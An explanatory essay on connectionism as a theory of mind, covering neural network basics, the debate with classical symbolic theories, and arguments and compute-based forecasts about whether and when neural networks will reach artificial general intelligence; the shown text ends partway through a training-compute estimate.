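# Connectionism and artificial general intelligence: what the neural-network view of mind implies for thinking machines

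## What does it mean to say that the mind is a neural network?

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units, whose connection strengths change through learning, best explain cognition. It arose as an alternative to the idea that the mind resembles a digital computer, which follows a program to manipulate symbols. Interest in it has returned because nearly all leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems are networks of the same general kind, including the large language models behind chatbots, which learn to predict text. People who accept connectionism as an account of the human mind often conclude that such machines can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). There is no agreed definition of AGI, but a working one is a machine that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks.

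"The mind is a neural network" can mean at least four things, ranging from a fact of anatomy to a thesis that might imply that nobody has beliefs. The differences are easier to see with an example of a working network.

### Units, weights and layers

Each unit in an artificial neural network holds a single number, its activation. Connections run from unit to unit, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To compute its own activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

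y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and y is the result. The function f may be a threshold, which outputs 1 if the sum is high enough and 0 otherwise, or a smooth curve that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. f has to be nonlinear, because if every unit passed on its weighted sum unchanged, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

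Input units receive the data, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie in between. All the units compute much the same simple function, so differences in what networks can do must come mainly from the weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) compares the weights to the program of a conventional computer.

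The function "exclusive or" shows why hidden units matter. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its value is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single threshold unit can compute it. Suppose one could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ that the weighted sum must reach before the unit outputs 1. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ must be greater than 0. Either input alone must produce a 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then, when both inputs are 1, the sum is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit outputs 1 where it should output 0.

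Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. Both take a weight of 1 from each input. One has a threshold of 0.5, so it fires if at least one input is on (an "or" unit). The other has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only if both are on (an "and" unit). The output unit takes a weight of +1 from the "or" unit and −1 from the "and" unit, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
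|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Plotting the four input pairs as the corners of a square shows why the hidden layer helps. A single threshold unit can only divide the square with one straight line, and the two corners where the output should be 1 are diagonally opposite, so no line separates them from the other two. The hidden layer recodes the inputs so that (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden pattern, which a single line can separate from the others. Large networks do something similar over many layers, with each layer recoding the output of the one below.

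### Learning from error

A person can choose nine numbers by hand, but useful networks have far too many weights for that, so a training procedure has to find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a network that sorts photographs of faces by sex. The weights start at random values. The training program feeds in the brightness of each pixel of a photograph, compares the output with the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would bring the output closer to the label. It repeats this with many photographs over many rounds. If training goes well, the network also correctly sorts faces that were not in the training set.

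Backpropagation, the most widely used method of this kind, changes each weight by the rule

Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

where E is the error (typically the squared difference between actual and correct output), ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows, and η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. If raising a certain weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the rate is 0.2, and with η at 0.5 the weight goes down by 0.1.

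That rate is hard to find for weights deep inside the network, because the training data contain the right values for the output units but not for the hidden units. Backpropagation therefore starts at the output, where the error can be measured directly, and works backwards. A hidden unit's contribution to the error depends on how wrong each output was and how strongly the unit feeds into it, and the chain rule of calculus gives the exact amount. The same calculation then repeats for the layer below. Backpropagation requires a smooth f, because a hard threshold is flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show which way to move a weight.

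In 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed what this sort of learning might mean for psychology by training a network, with a simpler form of error correction, to produce the past tense of English verbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the network learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs it had not met. It picked up patterns among the irregular verbs, such as "send"/"sent" and "build"/"built". Partway through training it also made errors like those of small children, adding the regular ending to irregular forms, although nobody had written the rule "add -ed" into it. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the model did badly on some novel regular verbs, which they took as a sign that networks are good at matching patterns and bad at general rules. Much of the later argument about connectionism is about the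 same issue in bigger networks.

### Distributed representation

A network can represent things by giving each one its own unit. Neuroscientists joke about the "grandmother neuron", a cell that fires when, and only when, its owner thinks of her grandmother. Connectionists generally favour distributed representation, in which a pattern of activation over many units represents each item, and each unit helps to represent many items.

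In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used a hand-made code of this type. It had eight input units and represented "dogs" as 11000011, "cats" as 11001100 and "fish" as 11110000. The first two units are on for all three animals, so only the whole pattern identifies the animal. Eight on-off units can represent eight items if each unit stands for one item, but they have 256 possible patterns.

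Training tends to produce distributed codes even when no one designs them. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, came to distinguish consonants from vowels through two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, with no single unit dedicated to either. Such codes survive damage fairly well because losing a few units distorts many patterns slightly but erases none. Similarities between patterns can also reflect similarities between the things they represent, whereas the written words "cat" and "dog" share nothing that reflects what the animals have in common.

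### From threshold logic to deep learning

The idea is older than the modern computer. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, showed that networks of idealised threshold neurons could compute the formulas of logic, much as the "exclusive or" network does. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned by adjusting its own weights in response to examples. In *Perceptrons* (1969) Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that many tasks were beyond such machines if they had only one layer of adjustable weights, and "exclusive or" became the standard example. A few researchers had already trained networks with more layers, but funding and attention in the United States moved to programs that manipulate symbols, and most work on networks stalled until the 1980s.

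Connectionism revived in 1986, when a paper by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, and Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues published their two-volume manifesto, *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Networks of that period usually had one or two hidden layers. After Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton demonstrated a much deeper network for recognising images in 2012, researchers learned to train networks of five to several hundred layers on graphics processors, and the name "deep learning" stuck. The transformer, which today's language models are built on, followed in 2017. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) attribute the recent successes to scale, data, training methods and new architectures. They write that the basic recipe of weighted links and a learning rule has stayed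 the same since the beginning.

### The classical rival

Connectionists set out to replace, or at least reinterpret, the classical theory of mind, which holds that thinking is computation over symbols. A classical symbol system builds complex expressions out of reusable parts and transforms them by rules that depend only on how the parts fit together. For example, one rule takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and returns P, whatever P and Q are about. With this rule, the system can derive "it is raining" from "it is raining and the road is wet". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built programs of this kind to model how people solve problems, and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the underlying theory.

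Much of the debate depends on what counts as having parts. Tim van Gelder proposed, and many in the debate accept, that a representation is classical if producing it also produces its constituents. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "John", "loves" and "Mary". A distributed pattern for the same thought may let someone calculate the three elements without containing any of them as a separate piece. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) understood connectionism as the attempt to produce intelligent behaviour without operations on structured symbolic expressions. They argued that it fails because it cannot explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

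Connectionists and their opponents disagree about which description explains thought, not about what neural networks and ordinary computers can compute. Threshold units can act as "and", "or" and "not" gates, so a big enough network can copy the circuits of a computer, and ordinary computers routinely simulate networks. Smolensky called the choice between the two machines, taken by itself, a "nonissue".

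Cognitive scientists often approach this question through David Marr's 1982 argument that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedures. One of Marr's examples was the cash register. The total must be the same whatever order the shopper presents the goods in, and from facts like this we can tell that the problem is addition. These facts leave open whether the machine adds in decimal or binary, which is a question about its algorithm, and whether it uses gears or a chip,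 which is a question about its hardware.

Marr's levels of analysis help clarify the claim that the mind is a neural network. No classicist denies that the brain consists of neurons joined by synapses, which is a claim about implementation. The dispute is about the two levels above that, which concern the algorithms and representations the mind uses and what it computes.

### Networks as the hardware of a classical mind

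Implementational connectionism holds that the brain's network runs a classical symbol system. On this view the mind is both a neural network and a symbol processor, just as a laptop is both an arrangement of transistors and a machine running a spreadsheet. The task of network research is then to find out how neurons store symbols and apply rules. The "exclusive or" network is a small example. Its hidden units compute "A or B" and "A and B", its output unit computes "the first but not the second", and a logician could write the whole computation as a formula.

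Some connectionists accept this division of labour. Critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn can accept it too, because psychology would still consist of symbols and rules, as their theory holds, and the network would be an engineering detail. This view gives connectionism the smallest role in explaining thought. If the brain's network thinks because it implements one particular kind of symbol system, an artificial network would also have to implement the right system in order to think. Knowing only that a machine is a network would therefore tell us very little about whether it can think.

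### Networks in place of symbols and rules

Eliminative connectionism makes the strongest claim. Its defenders, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls radical connectionists, think symbolic processing is a bad guess about how the mind works and want cognitive science to drop it. As evidence, they mostly cite things that people do well and classical programs did badly: tolerating noise and damage, taking account of context, generalising without being told to, and weighing many conflicting constraints at once.

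Paul Churchland, a philosopher who worked closely with the network modellers from about 1986, offered the fullest picture of what might replace symbols. The activations of all the units in a layer specify a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training organises this space so that similar things are represented by nearby points. For Churchland, a concept is a dense region of the space, and thinking is the transformation of one list of activations (a vector) into another. A network that has learned to tell male from female faces has a region for each, with typical faces near the centres and ambiguous ones along the border. The network can still reach the right region when part of the input is missing, and Churchland saw this as a model of how people jump to a plausible explanation from limited evidence.

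In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026), Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation Churchland supervised, applies the view to current AI. Brown argues that if Churchland was right, transforming vectors in a space that maps the subject matter is reasoning, and the space is the model of the world. This would answer two common objections: that language models cannot really reason because they do not follow logical steps, and that they cannot know anything because they lack a model of the world. The argument will not persuade a critic who doubts that people reason in this way. Brown also acknowledges that a language model gets its knowledge second-hand, from text, and that Churchland often criticised language as a poor medium for representing the world.

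Churchland wanted to eliminate the symbols of cognitive science, and he also expected a mature neuroscience to do away with beliefs and desires. We use these in everyday explanations of behavior, which philosophers call folk psychology. For example, we explain a person's walk to the kitchen by a desire for beer and a belief that there is some in the fridge. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon turned Churchland's expectation into an argument about networks: if a certain kind of connectionist model turns out to be right about human memory, then there are no beliefs as ordinarily conceived. They thought it was too early to tell whether such models are right.

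Ramsey and colleagues argued that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs also have separate effects. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have used both, so either belief could lead Clouseau to infer that he is lying. In the common-sense view, there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion on this occasion. Ramsey and colleagues used the term "propositional modularity" for the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause other beliefs and actions.

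They then built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and trained it on 16 propositions, some true ("Dogs have fur") and some false ("Fish have legs"). Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network stores the information that dogs have fur, but no single part of it records that fact. Because each output depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many outputs, it makes no sense to ask whether the stored item about dogs contributed to a given response about cats. A second network, trained on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in many weights throughout the network, and none of the differences could count as the added belief. The two networks also shared no feature, describable in connectionist terms, that made both of them store "Dogs have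 fur".

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory is like this, beliefs do not exist, just as caloric does not. Chemists once thought heat was caloric, a weightless fluid, but nothing in the later theory of heat corresponded to it, so scientists decided that it had never existed. They kept the concept of temperature because it turned out to be the average energy of moving molecules.

The obvious objection is that the network is a toy. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that their argument is conditional, so it does not require the network to be an accurate model of the mind, and that even the toy generalises: it responded correctly to "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. They also denied that a belief is the pattern of activation a proposition evokes, because the patterns are brief, while people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about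 it. A disposition to produce the pattern can last as long as a belief, but in such a network all these dispositions are stored in the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive, as the Clouseau case requires.

They conceded that a trained network might store its propositions separately in some hidden way that nobody had yet found, and that discovering this would seriously undermine the argument. In 1990 this was only a possibility. Researchers can now alter a network's internal representations and observe how its output changes, so the question can be at least partly investigated by experiment.

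Other critics attack the step from the model to the conclusion. The network passes signals in only one direction, and a system without feedback is too weak to explain even short-term memory, so the absence of beliefs in it proves little about brains. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a more general point: quantum physics does not bear out our everyday picture of medium-sized objects, yet nobody concludes that there are no tables. This seems the better reply. The comparison with caloric works only if each belief must correspond to a separate part of the mechanism, and Ramsey and colleagues read that requirement into common sense. Some philosophers deny that common sense includes it, and a few deny that folk psychology is a theory about inner mechanisms at all.

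The argument also applies to fewer networks than the paper's title suggests. It covers only models that have widely distributed storage and no interpretable units, and that their builders present as accounts of psychology rather than of the underlying hardware. An implementational connectionist can therefore accept every step and still hold that people have beliefs.

### Symbolic descriptions as approximations

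Smolensky's position lies between the two. He began by distinguishing following rules from having a skill. A beginner in physics who works through a problem with a textbook formula is consciously applying rules, and a symbolic program models that well. An expert who sees the answer, or a native speaker who produces a grammatical sentence, does not consciously apply rules. Smolensky rejected the classical assumption that the expert applies similar rules unconsciously, partly because programs built on it had proved brittle and partly because every attempt to write down many kinds of expertise, above all common sense, as rules had failed.

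Smolensky proposed that intuition is carried out by a network whose units stand for features finer than any concept. In the past-tense model, "go" was a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The exact laws hold among these units. Concepts and rules describe whole patterns of units, and that description is incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared the two levels of description to classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are not exactly true, but they hold closely enough over a wide range, and quantum mechanics explains where and why.

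This puts the approximating view at odds with both the implementational and eliminativist views. Smolensky said that if a symbolic program gave an exact and complete account of intuitive thought, networks would be "merely implementations" and the research programme would have failed. Unlike the eliminativists, he kept rules wherever they are a good approximation. He expected the approximation to be best for conscious rule-following, which a network that could use language could carry out by recalling verbal instructions and acting on them one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues thought his comparison with physics understated the change. They noted that quantum mechanics arguably left the objects of classical physics in existence, and thought caloric was a better parallel.

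Smolensky placed his networks at a level above neurons, and they resembled the brain only in its most general features. He wrote that it was "far from clear" that connectionist models had the computational power for high-level cognitive tasks. That doubt is now more dated than the rest of the paper, because large language models write computer programs.

Griffiths and colleagues defend a modern version of the view, using Marr's levels of analysis. Logic, grammar and other symbolic systems describe the problems that minds have to solve, at the computational level. Networks describe how people and machines approximate the solutions, at the algorithmic level. The main reason to prefer this account to a purely symbolic one is the errors that people and machines make. An argument's validity does not depend on whether its conclusion is believable, yet people tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions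 they already believe, and language models show the same bias. Ku and colleagues report a starker example from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. The rules of counting define the task exactly, but they are a poor guide to how the network performed it.

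A classicist can reply that this version concedes very little, because the old dispute was about what is in the head, and logic can describe the problem even if nothing in the head is a symbol. Griffiths and colleagues leave that part open. They suspect the truth lies somewhere between networks implementing traditional symbolic systems and networks differing from them so much that we have to abandon symbols. To find out, researchers would have to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. That is easy for the "exclusive or" network, where each hidden unit has a plain meaning. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), it is hard to work out what any single weight is for in a trained network with billions of them, let alone the procedure behind a decision. Even if researchers found the procedure, they would still face the philosophical question of how closely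 a network must follow a set of rules to count as implementing them.

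## How does the view lead to the claim that general machine intelligence is near?

Connectionism is a theory about people, and no forecast about machines follows from it directly. Several steps lie in between, and many people accept some of them and reject others. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Human intelligence is the work of the brain, which is a network of simple units that learns by changing the strengths of its connections.
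2. With enough units and the right weights, an artificial neural network can do whatever the brain's network does.
3. Therefore AGI is possible.
4. Present training methods will find suitable weights, if developers supply enough data and computing power.
5. Therefore present methods will reach AGI.
6. Developers will have enough data and computing power within a few decades at most.
7. Therefore AGI will come soon.

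The argument draws three separate conclusions: AGI is possible, present methods will reach it, and it will come soon. Someone can accept that an artificial network could think while holding that nobody knows how to train one. Someone else can accept that present methods would eventually work but expect them to need a million times more computing power than anyone can build. A third person can expect AGI soon without trusting present methods, because researchers might find better ones in time.

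Connectionism itself appears only in line 1, and the possibility of AGI does not depend on it. AGI is possible if the brain is any mechanism that engineers can copy, whether it runs on symbols, networks or something else. The theory matters more to line 4, the claim that present training methods are good enough. If the brain gets its abilities from a general learning procedure applied to a mass of simple units, then applying another learning procedure to another mass of simple units looks like a reasonable bet. But if the brain's network implements an intricate symbol system that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to arrange, we have little reason to expect training to produce the same system.

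### Chalmers and the emulated brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that human-level AI is possible. This is the first step of a longer argument that machines as intelligent as people would design more intelligent ones, which would design better ones still. The first step has three premises: the human brain is a machine, we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and if we emulate it, there will be AI. By AI he meant artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average person. He concluded that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban stops people from using that capacity.

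Emulating the brain here means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that the brain is an organ, and every organ appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. He supported the second by claiming that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that doing this for a whole machine emulates the machine. The third is nearly true by definition, at least for anyone who judges intelligence by behaviour.

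Opponents of the argument deny different parts of it. J. R. Lucas denied that the brain is a mere machine, citing Gödel's theorem in logic. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block allowed that a machine might emulate the brain, but denied that it would therefore have a mind.

Chalmers answered most of these objections by making a weaker claim. His argument does not require AI to be a conventional computer, or a computer at all. If Penrose is right that the brain exploits special quantum processes, engineers can try to build something that exploits them too. Dreyfus objected to rule-following symbol systems, and he allowed that the brain might be a connectionist mechanism. To deal with Searle and Block, Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour and left consciousness and understanding for later. A dualist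 could still object that a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for this strong form of it, though he did not think the matter was entirely settled.

The argument is hard to fault, but its conclusion is limited. "Before long" means within centuries, and the only route to AI it describes is copying a brain, which is not what AI companies are trying to do. Chalmers thought machine learning might also work, but he regarded software as the main obstacle, since "no-one has come close to finding" the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. That was two years before a deep network for recognising images started the current boom, so his view of the software is out of date.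 Still, he was confident that AI was possible even though he thought the methods for it did not yet exist, which shows how far that conclusion is from the claim that AI is near.

He also gave an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument's weakness is that evolution may have succeeded by luck. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, any species that can think about the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion. The emulation argument avoids this problem because there are now billions of brains to copy, however unlikely it was that they would evolve.

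### Cannell's universal learning machine

Getting from "possible" to "possible with present methods" requires an argument that the brain learns much as our machines do. Jacob Cannell made this argument in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay for the online forum LessWrong. He compared two pictures of the brain. In the "evolved modularity" picture, which Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised in evolutionary psychology, the mind is a collection of largely innate programs for particular jobs, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. In Cannell's picture, evolution supplies a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else.

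A universal learning machine, as he defined it, starts with a prior, a utility function and a learning algorithm. The prior is an initial weighting of all the programs the machine might run, and the utility function scores how well things are going. The learning algorithm uses experience to shift the machine towards programs with higher expected scores, so the machine, unlike an ordinary computer, programs itself.

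Much of Cannell's evidence concerns brain regions that take on new functions. In a study from 2000, neuroscientists redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as normal ferrets. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process these echoes mainly in regions that sighted people use for vision. Cannell also argued that a genome can specify every connection in a worm's brain of a few hundred neurons, but is too small to do so for a human brain with some 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The human genome must therefore build large regions by repeating simple patterns, and leave the details to learning.

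The other half of his case was deep learning. Simple learning procedures running on fast graphics processors had come to dominate tests of vision and speech recognition, and had learned to play Atari games, with very little built-in knowledge. Some of the trained networks had also developed internal features like those in the corresponding areas of the cortex. Cannell took this to prove that combining a simple architecture with general learning is a path to AGI, and perhaps the only one. On that view, the remaining problem is mostly scale. He wrote that one graphics processor could train a network of about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections, a ten-thousandth of the number of each in the brain. He thought AGI might arrive around the time that artificial networks matched the brain's computing power, and that this could be "surprisingly close".

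One reader commented on the essay that the same brain regions do the same jobs in almost everyone, and that damage to one of them can cause a very specific disability, such as being unable to recognise faces. Many mammals can do complicated things almost as soon as they are born. The reader also distrusted the comparison with deep learning, because the networks of the time needed huge sets of labelled examples, while people need only a few. Cannell answered that damage to a computer's hardware also destroys any software stored there, so specific disabilities are consistent with both views. He called the evidence from rewired and repurposed brain regions decisive against innate special-purpose circuits in the cortex.

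He was probably right that damage cannot decide the matter, but "decisive" is too strong. The experiments show that one sensory region can take over from another, but not that grammar, planning or an understanding of other people comes from the same general procedure. Even if all of it does, line 4 also requires the brain's procedure and our machines' procedure to be about equally good. The reader's point about the number of examples counts directly against that, and it has turned out to matter more than the dispute about modules.

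### Sutskever on what a person can do in a tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever helped build the 2012 image network and later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2024 he gave a very short version of the argument at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A neuron takes very roughly a hundredth of a second to respond to its inputs, so a signal can pass through only about ten neurons in a row in a tenth of a second. If an artificial unit can do the work of a real neuron, a big enough ten-layer network can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, such as recognise a face.

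This argument supports line 2, the claim that an artificial network can do what the brain's network does. It assumes that one artificial unit is as good as one neuron, which many neuroscientists would dispute. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the talk as an example of theorising that is "incredibly simplistic and fanciful". But the argument loses little if the assumption is weakened. Even if imitating one neuron takes a thousand units in several layers, the result is still a network, only much bigger and deeper.

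A bigger limitation is that the argument shows only that suitable weights exist and gives no reason to think training will find them. Much of what people mean by intelligence also takes far longer than a tenth of a second. A network can work for longer by feeding its output back in as input, as a language model does when it writes one word after another, but then it has to continue for thousands of steps without straying from the task.

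Sutskever was more cautious about training a year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said today's models are a more extreme version of the first, because their developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspected that developers also choose training tasks that resemble the published tests, which would explain why the models did so well on tests but made baffling mistakes in practical work. He described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then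 fixes the second by bringing back the first. Coding models have improved a lot since November 2025, so this may no longer be typical, but his point about hours of practice does not depend on it.

Sutskever told Patel that one possible explanation of the difference was evolution, which has given people a small amount of very useful information. He found this plausible for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but much less so for mathematics and programming, which are recent. If people learn even these quickly and reliably, he said, they may "just have better machine learning, period".

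Cannell and Sutskever both think that people owe much of their ability to a powerful general way of learning. Cannell concluded that deep learning was already close to it, while Sutskever concluded that the brain uses some principle that present methods lack, because innate knowledge cannot account for the gap between people and machines. A general learner in the brain therefore supports line 4 only if machine learning methods are comparable, and the more of human ability we credit to learning, the worse those methods look.

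Sutskever treats the three conclusions separately. He told Patel that the way people learn is "a proof that it can be done", so AGI is possible. He added that neurons may compute more than we think, which would make AGI harder to build. The argument about a tenth of a second depends on their not doing so. He expected present methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Yet he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He did not explain how he reached this estimate. He also has a stake in the answer, since his new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to look for a different method.

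### Does success show that intelligence is easy to find?

A looser argument, common in online discussions, relies on the record of people who said that neural networks would fail. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), Steven Pinker wrote that human thought needs a more sophisticated architecture than a "uniform tangle of neurons". He listed things that would be hard for such a tangle: telling individuals from kinds, building a thought out of parts, using "all" and "some", and putting one thought inside another. Language models have since become good at many tasks that seem to require all of these. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton described a more general pattern, in which researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs and were outperformed by simpler methods that used more computing power. If crude methods keep succeeding where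 experts said they could not, intelligence may not be very hard to produce.

This is better evidence about line 4 than a comparison with the brain, because it comes from what trained networks have done. But it gives connectionism little support as a theory of mind. One of Sutton's main examples, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not a neural network. It won by searching through enormous numbers of positions on special hardware. Sutton's lesson is that computing power beats built-in knowledge, and that would hold just as well if brains worked in some entirely different way.

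There is also a jump from "networks did things that Pinker thought they could not do" to "networks will do everything that people can do". A run of successes is a good reason to expect more, but it doesn't show whether the remaining tasks are like the earlier ones. If Sutskever is right about generalisation, the remaining tasks may differ systematically, since developers have made most progress where they can collect or generate vast numbers of examples.

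### Yudkowsky's objection to arguing from resemblance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning that AI could kill everyone, attacked this style of argument in *Failure By Analogy* (2008). He described an inventor who builds a large, parallel, interconnected network, notes that the brain is also large, parallel and interconnected, and waits for intelligence to appear. He compared this inventor to an alchemist who coats lead with yellow glaze because gold is yellow. Many early flying machines copied the flapping wings of birds and did not fly.

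He thinks it is a mistake to infer that a machine will share one property with the brain because it shares another. An earthworm's brain is also a parallel network of neurons, so being one cannot be enough for intelligence. He suggested that the neurons may not even be the important part. Evolution may have used them because nothing better was available, and the brain may owe its abilities to the long process of selection that shaped it. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but they predicted that their aircraft would fly by calculating how air and wings behave, and the calculation would have been the same if birds had never existed. A builder of AI ought similarly to be able to explain why the design should produce intelligence.

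Yudkowsky also objected to the popular argument that networks must be the answer because decades of symbolic programs have failed to produce intelligence. This argument works only if symbols and networks are the only candidates, but other methods exist, including some based on probability theory. Networks had also failed to produce general intelligence for about 30 years.

This objection barely affects Chalmers's argument. Yudkowsky accepted that results can carry over between two processes that match very closely on the inside, and an emulation is meant to match the brain that closely. One of his readers pointed out that a sufficiently exact simulation of a bird would fly in its simulated air. The objection does apply to anyone who infers directly from "the brain is a network" that "this network will be intelligent". It applies partly to Cannell. He offered an explanation of why his kind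 of machine should work, with learning as the equivalent of lift in flight, but he still relied on resemblance when he used the size of the brain to estimate when AGI would arrive.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Fridman that his intuition had been wrong. He had not expected that adding more layers to transformers would lead all the way to AGI, and he said of the newly released model, "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". People still disagree about how much he was conceding. Some read his 2008 essays as mocking neural networks in general, and he did write at the time that he was "no fan of neurons". Others say he only ever denied that resembling the brain was a good reason to expect neural networks to work.

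GPT-4 is evidence of what large trained networks can do, and it would be the same evidence if nobody had ever compared them to brains. It also doesn't show that neurons were the important part. Training is itself a long process of selection, so the success of networks also fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that selection is what matters.

But the admission does count against the weight he put on the point. An argument can fail as a proof and still be a good reason to invest in an approach. In 2008 the only known example of general intelligence ran on a network that learned. That was some reason to invest in networks that learn, even for people who could not say why they should work, and those who acted on it did better than those who dismissed it. They were also lucky with the timing. Neural networks could do very little in 2008, and many people who accepted that the brain proved the idea workable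 still expected useful results to be a long way off.

### Forecasts from computing power

Predicting a date requires line 6, the claim that developers will soon have enough computing power. Forecasters usually estimate how much computing the brain does and then predict when machines will match it. They measure computing in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication.

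In a 1998 article, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. By his estimate, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap machines to be this fast in the 2020s.

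That part of the forecast was about right. A graphics card released for video gamers in 2022 performs around 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. But nobody can make one think like a person, so matching the brain's speed is not enough to produce human-like thought.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is more thorough. One of his methods estimates how many signals cross the brain's synapses. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross a synapse each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, it needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to reproduce them all. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.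 He thought there was a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

These are speeds, and a network has to learn before it can do anything. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated in 2020 how much computing it would take to train a machine that could transform the economy. She used several "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate the size of the job. The simplest is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to

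10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

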